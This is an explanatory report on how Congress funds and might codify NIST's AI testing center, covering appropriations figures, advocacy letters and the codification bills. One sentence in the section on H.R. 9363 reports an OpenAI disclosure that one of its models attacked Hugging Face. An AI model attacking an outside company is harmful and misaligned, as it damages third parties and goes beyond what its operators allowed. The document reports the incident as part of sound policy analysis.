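# Congressional funding for NIST's AI safety and evaluation work, 2023 to 2026

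## How Congress creates and pays for an office inside NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The center's staff test what models can do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and negotiate with AI companies for access to models, in some cases before release. Until June 2025 the center was called the US AI Safety Institute.

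The Commerce Department created the center in 2023, and Congress has since funded it at about $10 million a year without passing a law that establishes it or sets its duties. Some members now want such a law and have proposed giving the center two to ten times its current yearly funding. Passing the law would not by itself provide that money, because Congress authorizes programs in one kind of statute and funds them in another.

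### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that creates or permits a program. It may name a sum as guidance for later spending bills, but it does not let an agency spend that money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend money from the Treasury, and Article I of the Constitution forbids withdrawals from the Treasury without one. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write authorizations for NIST, while the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the yearly spending bills.

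The difference is visible in the wording. Near the top of the fiscal 2026 spending act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), a short section makes the money available by stating that the sums that follow "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated." An authorizing bill has no such sentence. The leading bill on the center, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting it would not by itself change the center's funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says the bill "provides" $20 million each year, a common shorthand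 that misdescribes the law.

The reverse, funding an office that no statute establishes, is lawful and fairly common. A House rule lets members object to an unauthorized appropriation, but the House can waive the rule and often does, and the appropriation is still valid once it becomes law. Federal law does, however, require agencies to spend appropriated money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reads that requirement to allow an expense reasonably connected to the appropriation's purpose, provided that no law forbids the expense and no other appropriation covers it.

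For this test, an office is only a way of grouping staff and contracts. An agency head can group them under a new name if the work falls within the agency's powers and the reorganization respects any limits Congress has attached to the money. Under the fiscal 2026 package, for example, agencies need congressional approval before they shift funds to create or eliminate programs, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported.

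So the center's legality depends on what NIST is generally allowed to do. The NIST Act, the agency's basic statute, gives it broad authority to carry out measurement research, develop test methods and work with industry on voluntary standards. Congress added to this authority in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI systems and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Separately, the Stevenson-Wydler Act, as amended, lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies and universities.

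The center's activities fit fairly easily within these powers. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described memoranda of understanding with frontier AI companies that give the center privileged access to models before and after deployment. The companies also waive their terms of service so that the center's testers may try to break a model's safeguards. The presentation also listed research and data agreements with outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the think tank RAND. These arrangements are all voluntary, and NIST's AI provisions do not let it compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. An office would need a new statute to get those powers, even if Congress increased its budget.

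### From request to obligation

The money for this work goes through a yearly budget process that starts well over a year before anyone spends it. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. NIST first sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the President then sends Congress a budget request. These cycles overlap. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June 2026, shows the agency with a fiscal 2026 spending plan under review, a fiscal 2027 request before Congress and a fiscal 2028 request in preparation.

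A budget request is only a proposal, which Congress can ignore. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $831.9 million for NIST, and Congress enacted $1,847.1 million.

The request goes to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which each draft a Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill. This yearly bill funds NIST, the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The committees amend and vote on their drafts in sessions called markups. Each committee also publishes a report or statement alongside its bill, with explanations and instructions that are not in the bill's text.

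The two chambers then have to agree on one text, and are supposed to do so before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. For fiscal 2026 they missed that date by months. The Senate committee had reported its bill on 17 July 2025, but the year began without a final act. A record-long government shutdown followed, and agencies then ran on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds funding at the previous year's rate. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that negotiators released a compromise on 5 January 2026, the House passed it 397 to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 on 15 January. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost a third of the way through the fiscal year.

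Such delays matter more to a small, growing office than to an established one, because a continuing resolution carries the old funding level forward and usually bars new activities. An office that expects an increase must wait for it, sometimes all year. For fiscal 2025, Congress never passed a regular CJS bill and instead extended the previous year's levels for most accounts through September, according to the Congressional Research Service.

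The fiscal 2027 bill has moved no faster. The House committee took it up on 13 May 2026, the date of its chairman's opening statement, *Cole Remarks at FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (Cole, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) has a print date of 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year, and a notice that it is still a draft in preparation for markup.

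A final act normally comes with an explanatory statement, in which the negotiators divide large sums into smaller ones and tell agencies what they expect. These instructions, whether in the statement or in the earlier committee reports, are called report language. They carry less legal weight than the act's text, but they are the only place where an office as small as the center is named next to a dollar figure.

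Even then, the center cannot yet spend the money. Agencies in the fiscal 2026 CJS bill had 45 days from enactment to produce spending plans, which made the deadline 9 March. The 27 March *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed NIST's plan as under executive branch review, and their June calendar lists it the same way. OMB must also release the money in portions (apportionment). Only then can the agency obligate funds, or legally commit to pay, for example by hiring an employee or signing a contract for cloud computing. The money in NIST's research account stays available until NIST has spent it, so the center would not lose what it has left on 30 September because of a late start.

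### Where the center sits in NIST's accounts

Congress funds NIST through three accounts. One pays for construction and maintenance, another for manufacturing programs, and the third, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), for the agency's laboratories. The center draws on STRS. In the fiscal 2026 act, the STRS paragraph provides $1,249,239,000 for the "necessary expenses" of NIST and attaches a few conditions, but it does not mention artificial intelligence or the center.

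The paragraph reserves $405.3 million of that sum, about a third, for earmarks, money that Congress directs to named outside projects and that only passes through NIST's budget. The remaining $843.9 million funds NIST's laboratories and is the right figure to compare with the center's budget. The total is misleading because, as Gates and Szakal show, STRS rose by $392.1 million from fiscal 2025 while its laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million.

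In the explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" of the laboratory funding for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

| Level | Fiscal 2026 amount | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | $1,847.1 million | Sum of the three accounts in the act |
| STRS account | $1,249.2 million | Text of the act |
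| Laboratory funding | $843.9 million | STRS account minus $405.3 million in earmarks |
| NIST's AI work | At least $55 million | Explanatory statement |
| The center | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |

The center's share is about 1.2 percent of laboratory funding and about half a percent of NIST's total. The statement sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole ("no less than") but only a maximum for the center ("up to"), so NIST could give the center less than $10 million and still follow the instruction. It seems to have given slightly more. Gates and Szakal put the center's current funding at $11.0 million, which the administration wants to raise to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. They do not explain the extra $1 million. FedScoop, like most outside accounts, uses $10 million, and the difference is too small to affect any argument about the center's size.

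The act reserves $175 million by name for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that advises small manufacturers, and NIST may not spend that money on anything else. The act has no such line for the center. The rest of the $55 million goes to AI work elsewhere in NIST, much of it in the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and larger unit with its own AI evaluation program. When laboratory funding falls, NIST's managers decide which programs lose money. Their stated plan for fiscal 2026 was to protect priority fields, including critical and emerging technologies, and to spread the reduction over everything else. That has probably favored the center so far, though different managers could choose differently.

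### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that assigned NIST work on guidelines and testing. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the new institute depended on the money Congress gave NIST.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. The order had prompted its creation, but the revocation did not affect the institute's authority, which came from NIST's standing powers, or its money, which came from the STRS account.

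Because no statute established the institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to change it. In June 2025 he announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the change as a break with regulation in the name of national security. The center is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Its other duties are to assess foreign AI systems, including searching for hidden backdoors, and to represent US interests against what the department regards as burdensome regulation abroad.

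The center stayed within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements, a practice the institute began in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the commerce secretary alone decided to remove "safety" from the title and change the priorities. A later secretary could change the office again or close it, subject to any conditions on reorganizations in the current appropriations act.

Codification, which means writing an office that the executive created into statute with named duties and powers, would change that. The draft text of Obernolte's bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would do this by amending the 2020 AI initiative act. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 but did not settle the funding. Obernolte called the $20 million authorization "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then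 withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the center needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored a higher figure but wanted to get the number right without endangering the bill.

The bill was still pending in late July, and the center still has no statute establishing it. Obernolte also wrote a broader AI bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without him.

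Even if Congress had authorized $100 million for the center, the CJS bill would still have set its actual budget. Congress could therefore pass Obernolte's measure, giving the center a permanent place in law and more duties, and keep appropriating about $10 million a year. People disagree about whether codification on those terms would change the center's capacity, meaning its staff, computing, access to models and secure facilities, and the tests it can complete with them.

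## The view that only appropriations create capacity

Some argue that codifying the center without new money would leave it doing roughly what it does now. Testing a frontier model takes people who know how to attack it and computers to run it on, and NIST has to pay for both every year. Obernolte's bill would fund neither. In their view, a shortage of money is what limits the center's work, and other changes would make little difference until Congress fixes it.

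Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Testing advanced AI models takes specialist staff, computing and secure places to work.
2. These cost money every year, because salaries recur and each new model needs new tests.
3. Only an appropriation supplies that money. A statute that codifies the center does not.
4. NIST can already turn money into testing under its existing powers, and a statute would not make a given sum go further.

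*Conclusion:* codification alone would leave the center's capacity unchanged, while a larger appropriation would raise it even without codification.

Opponents rarely dispute the first three premises, but they deny the fourth, for different reasons. Supporters of codification think a permanent office could do more with the same $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, suggests that the stability of a statute might help the center attract talent. Other critics doubt that NIST can turn extra money into useful testing while companies can withhold their models and officials can ignore the results.

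### What the letters asked for

Advocates have argued for funding mostly in letters to the appropriations committees. The first came on 5 January 2024, two months after the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. Senators Todd Young (R-IN), Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Mike Rounds (R-SD), and Maria Cantwell (D-WA) asked the leaders of the Senate CJS appropriations subcommittee for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

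Some accounts name Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead of Cantwell. The law firm Akin Gump did so in *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). The mistake probably arose because Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young had led the Senate's work on AI together. Young's press release, *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024), lists the same four names as the letter.

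The senators also wrote that they understood NIST would use the money to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), speed up its work on testing environments, help form a joint research center, and support the consortium of companies and other organizations that advised the institute. The institute had been announced but needed money to become a working office. The senators did not ask for new legal powers in this letter, and none of these activities required any.

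Congress agreed that March to provide up to the amount they wanted. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* quotes Schumer calling the money "a strong down payment" and reports that he said he had fought for it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* shows that the four senators also welcomed it as initial funding. Both descriptions imply that larger sums would follow, but FedScoop reports the same $10 million in each of three fiscal years.

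A much larger coalition wrote to House and Senate appropriators on 23 April 2024, asking them to give NIST's STRS account an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). This was the full increase the Biden administration had requested. It would have paid for AI work across NIST, including the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and not just for the institute, so it is not directly comparable to the $10 million.

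The signatories also complained that the spending law that gave the institute its first money had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. Many of the agency's buildings were already in such disrepair that researchers had to improvise around them. A new office inside NIST relies on the agency's buildings and on many of its staff, so giving the office its own funding does not fully protect it from cuts to the rest of NIST. Dan Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, said NIST could not fulfill its AI mission "without immediate, adequate financial support."

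The Federation counted more than 80 signatory organizations on the day. Gastfriend (2024), writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped lead the effort, later put the number above 90. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. This breadth shows that the request was uncontroversial, but it is weaker evidence that money was what limited the institute. Companies gave up nothing by signing, and a better-funded institute would still have had no power to compel them to do anything.

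The coalition tried again for fiscal 2026 with far fewer members. In a letter to leading House appropriators dated 15 May 2025, published by Public Knowledge (2025), 24 organizations repeated the request for $47.7 million. They had to reuse the Biden-era figure because the Trump administration had so far released only a budget outline, which had a single line for NIST and did not mention the agency's AI work. Anthropic was the only leading frontier model developer to sign.

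In a fiscal 2027 letter dated 21 April 2026, 26 outside organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to House appropriators, asking Congress to maintain and increase funding for NIST and the center. They did not request a specific sum. The letter is sometimes misleadingly called a House letter. No leading frontier developer signed it under its own name.

Their starting point was also a little misleading. They cited the $1.85 billion that Congress had appropriated for NIST and urged lawmakers to raise such funding. More than a third of that total was earmarks, which pay for none of the center's testing. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, had welcomed the same total in January as a major increase for NIST, although the agency's laboratory funding fell that year. If money is the binding limit, the relevant figure is the amount that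 reaches the laboratories.

The lack of a specific figure is a bigger problem for the argument. If a shortage of money is holding the center back, its advocates should be able to say roughly how much it needs. So far they have asked for $10 million to start the institute, then $47.7 million for all of NIST's AI work, and most recently an unspecified increase. Obernolte's $100 million is only a sponsor's estimate.

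Few of these advocates believe that only appropriations create capacity, either. Cantwell and Young, who asked for the first $10 million, also led the Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 bill to authorize the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University signed both the April 2024 request for money and a coalition letter, quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee release, that urged Congress to grant the institute "appropriate authorization." They presumably thought that a statute would add something to the funding.

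### Kratsios on recruiting

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the most senior official to say publicly that the center needs more money. At a House Science Committee hearing on 22 July 2026, Obernolte asked him whether it had adequate resources. Kratsios replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported. He said government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted an organization that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty," or limited periods of government service.

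On its own, this was a mild answer to a friendly question. Kratsios's written statement for the hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), does not mention the center, and he gave no figure in the reported exchange. He does not oppose codification. In January he told lawmakers that it was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

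The administration's budget request is firmer evidence. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), describes a proposed increase of $16.053 million for the center in fiscal 2027. About $11 million would expand its evaluations of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would fund research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations of them. The increase would also support 34 new positions for AI work. The administration requested this while proposing to cut most of NIST's other programs, including quantum and biotechnology measurement, so it was willing to favor the center when money was short. The request also came in April, more than two months before the committee approved Obernolte's bill, and the charter does not make the new positions depend on a statute.

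The fourth premise is most vulnerable on recruiting, however. Federal law caps most civil-service salaries, so a larger appropriation would let NIST hire more people but would not by itself let it match an AI company's offer to a particular researcher. NIST can get around this in part by paying contractors or borrowing staff from universities, and some people will accept lower pay for a year or two of public service. Beyond that, Congress would have to change the law on pay as well as the budget.

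The British experience gives the argument more support. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing with almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the center. The institute has no statute of its own, so a government can evidently build a large testing office with funding alone. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of funding, because the institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Credits in company documents are also an incomplete measure of what either office found.

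Transformer's ratio appears to include about $15 million for the center this year. Besides its appropriation, the center has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for agencies' technology projects, so the CJS bill is not quite its only source of money. But Congress appropriated the fund's money too, and NIST presumably has to repay the loan from later budgets, so the loan does little to weaken the third premise.

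### Whether a yearly appropriation gives enough assurance

One objection is that Congress funds the center one year at a time. The next CJS bill could leave the center out, and even if it did not, NIST could spend less than the ceiling. A researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job will want to know whether the post will exist in two years, and a company sharing an unreleased model will want to know who will be responsible for its secrets. If this uncertainty makes either hold back, the center gets less testing from each dollar than it would with a secure future, and the fourth premise fails.

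Agencies are running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026, and negotiations are still under way, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation, an advocacy group, warns that without stronger protections in the bills, the administration could delay or redirect research money. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would also shrink the account that pays for the center, NIST's laboratory funding, to $725 million, which is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

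Although Congress appropriates STRS money one year at a time, the money does not expire, so NIST can carry some of it forward to finish a project or keep paying someone already on staff. The remaining risk is that new money may not follow.

Defenders of this view reply that Congress has kept funding the work without an authorizing statute. It first funded the institute in fiscal 2024, extended that funding through fiscal 2025, and provided money again in fiscal 2026, after a change of administration and the institute's renaming as a center.

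The fiscal 2025 renewal is little evidence of what Congress thought of the institute because, as Public Knowledge noted, a full-year continuing resolution carried the existing arrangement forward. Congress made a fresh decision to renew the money only in fiscal 2026, when the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ named the center. One deliberate renewal is limited evidence, but it carries more weight because a Republican Congress and president chose to keep funding an office that a Democratic administration had created.

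Companies have not waited for a statute, either. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the center in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did so later. It is hard to know from outside whether they would share more with a permanent office. Recruits who come for a two-year tour of duty, as Kratsios proposes, need the center to last two years, which its record so far makes a reasonable bet, but those looking for a career in government would want more than that. A statute would partly reassure them by making the office harder to abolish, but Congress would still decide each year how much to spend on it.

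The renewals are also little evidence that the center will grow. Congress has set the same $10 million ceiling each time, despite Schumer's talk of a down payment and three coalition letters asking for more. That amount may reassure current staff, but it would not pay for 34 more employees.

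## The view that codification matters before new money arrives

Supporters of codification mostly agree that the center needs more money, but they want Congress to establish it in law without waiting for a larger budget. A new administration can close or repurpose an office that exists only by executive decision, and the government would then lose much of what earlier budgets had paid for. A statute would make the center harder to abolish. It could also define the center's purpose, help it hire, and set a funding target for appropriators. If this is right, codification is worthwhile even with a budget of $10 million a year, because the center would be better able to use any later increase.

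Obernolte argued for continuity at a House Science Committee hearing in January 2026, where he said he would soon introduce a codification bill. According to MeriTalk, he said that the office had kept many of the same functions under both presidents, and that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency." He wanted a body with a long-term mission because he saw the center's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. A bipartisan House task force he co-led in the previous Congress had made similar recommendations.

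Recent history supports him only in part. The office survived the 2025 change of administration without a statute, but its name and priorities changed. If Congress had passed the Senate's 2024 codification bill, the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" would have been in the NIST Act, and Lutnick would have needed another act of Congress to drop it. He could probably still have moved staff toward cybersecurity and foreign models, because the bill's list of functions was broad.

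Kratsios, who backed codification at the same hearing, also described the center's role. He said NIST should concentrate on what it does well, which for him meant technical standards, "the focus that they should have." In July, by contrast, he spoke of recruiting people to test and evaluate models. The two statements are compatible, but his emphasis changed considerably in six months under the same president. Anyone who wants the center to keep testing frontier models therefore has a reason to want that duty in a statute. The wording would matter, because a law that emphasized standards, as Kratsios did in January, could make testing secondary.

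### Four bills in two Congresses

Cantwell, Young and seven other senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178; U.S. Congress, 2024) in April 2024. Obernolte and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497; U.S. Congress, 2024) that September. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026 as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Congress, 2026). Obernolte's current bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). In the table, "special experts" means technical staff whom NIST or the center may hire outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay.

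| Bill | Main duties of the office | Hiring powers | Authorized sum | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178 (2024), committee version | Voluntary best practices and testing standards, support for red teaming, metrics, guidance on AI-generated content | Raises NIST's limit on special experts from 15 to 30 and extends the power to the end of 2035 | None for the institute | Reported to the Senate in December 2024; no floor vote |
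| H.R. 9497 (2024) | Measurement research, evaluations and benchmarks, support for voluntary standards | Extends NIST's power to hire special experts by two years, to 2029 | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | Approved in committee in September 2024; no floor vote |
| S. 3952 (2026) | Seventeen functions, from assessing AI systems to listing occupations that need training | Extends NIST's power to hire special experts through 2035 | None for the center | Introduced in February 2026; no committee vote recorded |
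| H.R. 9363 (2026) | Evaluations of American and foreign frontier systems, including classified tests; security research; support for standards | Up to 15 special experts for the center itself | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 through 2032 | Approved in committee 29 to 0 in June 2026; no floor vote by late July |

Both 2024 bills ran out of time. The House committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote two days after its introduction, according to a timeline on The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation. The committee's own page, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee, 2024), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters, but the full House never voted on it. Congress's budget analysts sent their cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (Congressional Budget Office, 2024), on 18 December, the same day Cantwell's committee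 reported S. 4178 to the full Senate. Both bills expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Support from the largest AI companies was evidently not enough to get either bill scheduled for a floor vote.

S. 3952, the 2026 bill, has advanced less than its predecessor. The last action listed for it on The Lobby's page is an order for a star print, a corrected reprint of the text.

H.R. 9363 has gone furthest this time. At the June markup, Obernolte replaced his original text with a substitute, and the committee added amendments by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The next public step was the July hearing with Kratsios, where Obernolte argued for his bill, according to FedScoop. He cited OpenAI's disclosure the day before that one of its models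 had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and said the incident underscored the urgency of the center's mission. The House had not voted on the bill by the time of the hearing.

Obernolte has also proposed codifying the center through the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a discussion draft that he and Trahan released in June. Roll Call reports that the draft's other policies include safety provisions for frontier models and the preemption of many state AI laws. Preemption is far more divisive than the center, so codification probably has a better chance in a separate bill.

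The two live bills would create different offices. The center's mission in S. 3952 is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its functions include assessing systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer, and also cover computer hardware supply chains, fraud, and data standards for scientific research. By contrast, the House bill as introduced requires the center's director to evaluate frontier systems from the United States and "a foreign adversary." It also requires a process for voluntary agreements under which the center can run classified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

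That difference affects how well a statute would protect the center's current work. Under S. 3952, a future secretary who lost interest in frontier testing could cite a long list of other duties and still comply with the law. The House bill would make that much harder, but the director would decide which systems count as "covered frontier systems" and could shrink the testing program by defining the term narrowly.

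Obernolte's bill would also codify the center only temporarily. As introduced, it expires five years after enactment. If the President signed it in December 2026, it would protect the center through the change of presidential term in January 2029 but would lapse in December 2031, before the next change in January 2033. H.R. 9497 had a six-year limit. The Senate bills set end dates for some of the related programs but not for the office itself. If its authorization lapsed, the center could continue under NIST's general powers, as it does now, but it would again depend on the commerce secretary's support.

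Even while in force, such a law could not make an administration run the center well. H.R. 9363 requires the secretary to establish the center and appoint a qualified director within three months, but it does not set a minimum staff or budget. A hostile secretary could leave posts empty or assign the work to people with other jobs without formally closing the center.

### How the bills would fund the center

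H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million for the center for each of fiscal years 2027 through 2032, to be appropriated to the commerce secretary "to carry out this section." But it does not require appropriators to add that money to what NIST already gets. They could satisfy the clause by raising the STRS account by $10 million, or by leaving the account alone and telling NIST to move another $10 million to the center from other laboratory programs. The second option, which would leave less for the rest of NIST, is a real possibility because the House has proposed cutting laboratory funding in fiscal 2027.

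The expiration date also does not quite match the period for which the bill authorizes funding. If the law took effect in December 2026, it would expire about two months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorizes money.

The bills also differ on whether creating the center depends on funding. In H.R. 9497, the clause establishing the center began with the words "Subject to the availability of appropriations," so the duty to set it up depended on there being money for it. H.R. 8516, another House bill from 2026, uses the same condition, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, another legislative tracking site. H.R. 9363 as introduced has no such phrase and directs the secretary to establish the center within 60 days.

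In practice this difference is smaller than it looks. Leaving out the phrase creates no funds, and including it would be no real obstacle, because the STRS account can already pay for the center. But if Congress stopped mentioning the center in its spending instructions, the phrase would let a reluctant administration argue that no money was available for it and that the duty no longer applied. That argument would be harder to make under H.R. 9363.

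The Senate bills create the office and list its functions but don't specify funding. NIST would have to pay for those functions out of its current budget until appropriators gave it more. The committee version of S. 4178 might have added to the center's costs. It created a joint program with the Department of Energy to test AI systems, but required NIST to reimburse the department for the use of its computers, test facilities and experts unless officials waived the rule. S. 3952 keeps a provision on reimbursement. According to an unofficial summary by Congress.wiki (2026), agencies could use the national laboratories' resources if they reimbursed them. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, praised the bill in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), a collection of supporters' statements, but noted that NIST lacks resources.

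Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment at the June markup because he thought the bill gave the center too many responsibilities for $20 million a year. He withdrew it because he had no firm estimate, but said he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

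Four weeks later Obernolte told Kratsios that the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year." He still gave no breakdown by staff, computing or facilities. The figure may be about right, but so far it is one well-informed sponsor's view of what the work is worth, and appropriators cannot check it against a plan.

Codification might help produce the evidence needed to set the center's budget, which is a fair argument for passing the statute first. H.R. 9363 as introduced would require a yearly report on the center's budget, its goals, the measures Congress could use to judge it, and any shortages of skilled staff. The commerce secretary could also commission a study of whether the center should become a separate agency within the department and how much money it should have. The argument is weaker because the study is optional and the reports would go to the House Science and Senate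 Commerce Committees, not to the appropriators who decide the amount. Appropriators could also demand the same information through report language, without a new statute.

For now, the amount H.R. 9363 would authorize is too low to be a useful funding target. The administration has already requested $28.0 million for the center in fiscal 2027, $8 million more than the bill would authorize. The 2024 House bill would have authorized $10 million, the same amount the institute was already getting. Neither figure gives appropriators a reason to spend more than they had already been asked for, and Congress often appropriates less than it authorizes. If the bill authorized $100 million, the center's supporters could at least cite that figure each year.

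### Powers that would take effect without new money

If the center's budget stays the same, codification could help it most with hiring. Section 6 of the NIST Act already lets NIST appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual civil-service rules. The limit is 15 people for the whole agency, and the power expires in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office. H.R. 9363 as introduced would give the center 15 such positions of its own. The secretary could pay those people up to the salary that federal law sets for the Vice President, roughly $290,000 a year. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000.

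The bill could therefore help the center do more with the same money. A center that can pay $290,000 and skip the normal appointment process has a better chance of recruiting someone who knows how to attack a frontier model, and one such person may be more useful than two generalists. If Congress does nothing before the existing hiring power expires, NIST will lose its best means of competing with AI companies for staff just as the administration is trying to expand the center.

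But the power will cost money once NIST uses it. Fifteen experts at the maximum rate would cost about $4.4 million a year in salary, more than two-fifths of a $10 million budget that would also have to cover benefits and computing. The cap of 15 would also constrain a larger office. The administration wants 34 new positions for AI work in fiscal 2027, and fewer than half of them could be filled under the cap. Obernolte seems to have recognized the problem. At the June markup he offered a separate amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew that too because he did not yet know the right number.

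Congress could also fix the hiring problem without codifying the center. H.R. 9497 would have extended NIST's existing hiring authority by changing a few words in the NIST Act, and the committee version of S. 4178 would have doubled the number of positions through a similar amendment. Either change could go into another bill on its own, so the hiring argument supports new legislation but not necessarily legislation that codifies the center.

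H.R. 9363 would also protect companies' information immediately. It would exempt what companies give the center from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The center could not publish the material without a company's consent, and no federal, state or local agency could use it to regulate the company. The act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, which gives companies some protection, but a specific statute would leave less room for dispute. It might persuade a cautious developer to share more. The companies that now have agreements with the center signed them without this assurance, so the bill would probably affect what they share rather than whether they cooperate.

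S. 3952 contains a similar exemption but adds a restriction that could hinder the center's work. Only the company and the center could have access to the company's confidential material, and the center could give other agencies only combined information with identifying details removed. Read literally, the restriction would stop the center from showing those files to specialists at an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons laboratory, even when its own staff lacked the expertise to judge a risk. The House bill does not contain this restriction.

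Another provision of H.R. 9363 would give the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send findings directly to the National Security Council. This would cost almost nothing and could make senior officials more likely to see the center's results, though it would not require them to act on those results.

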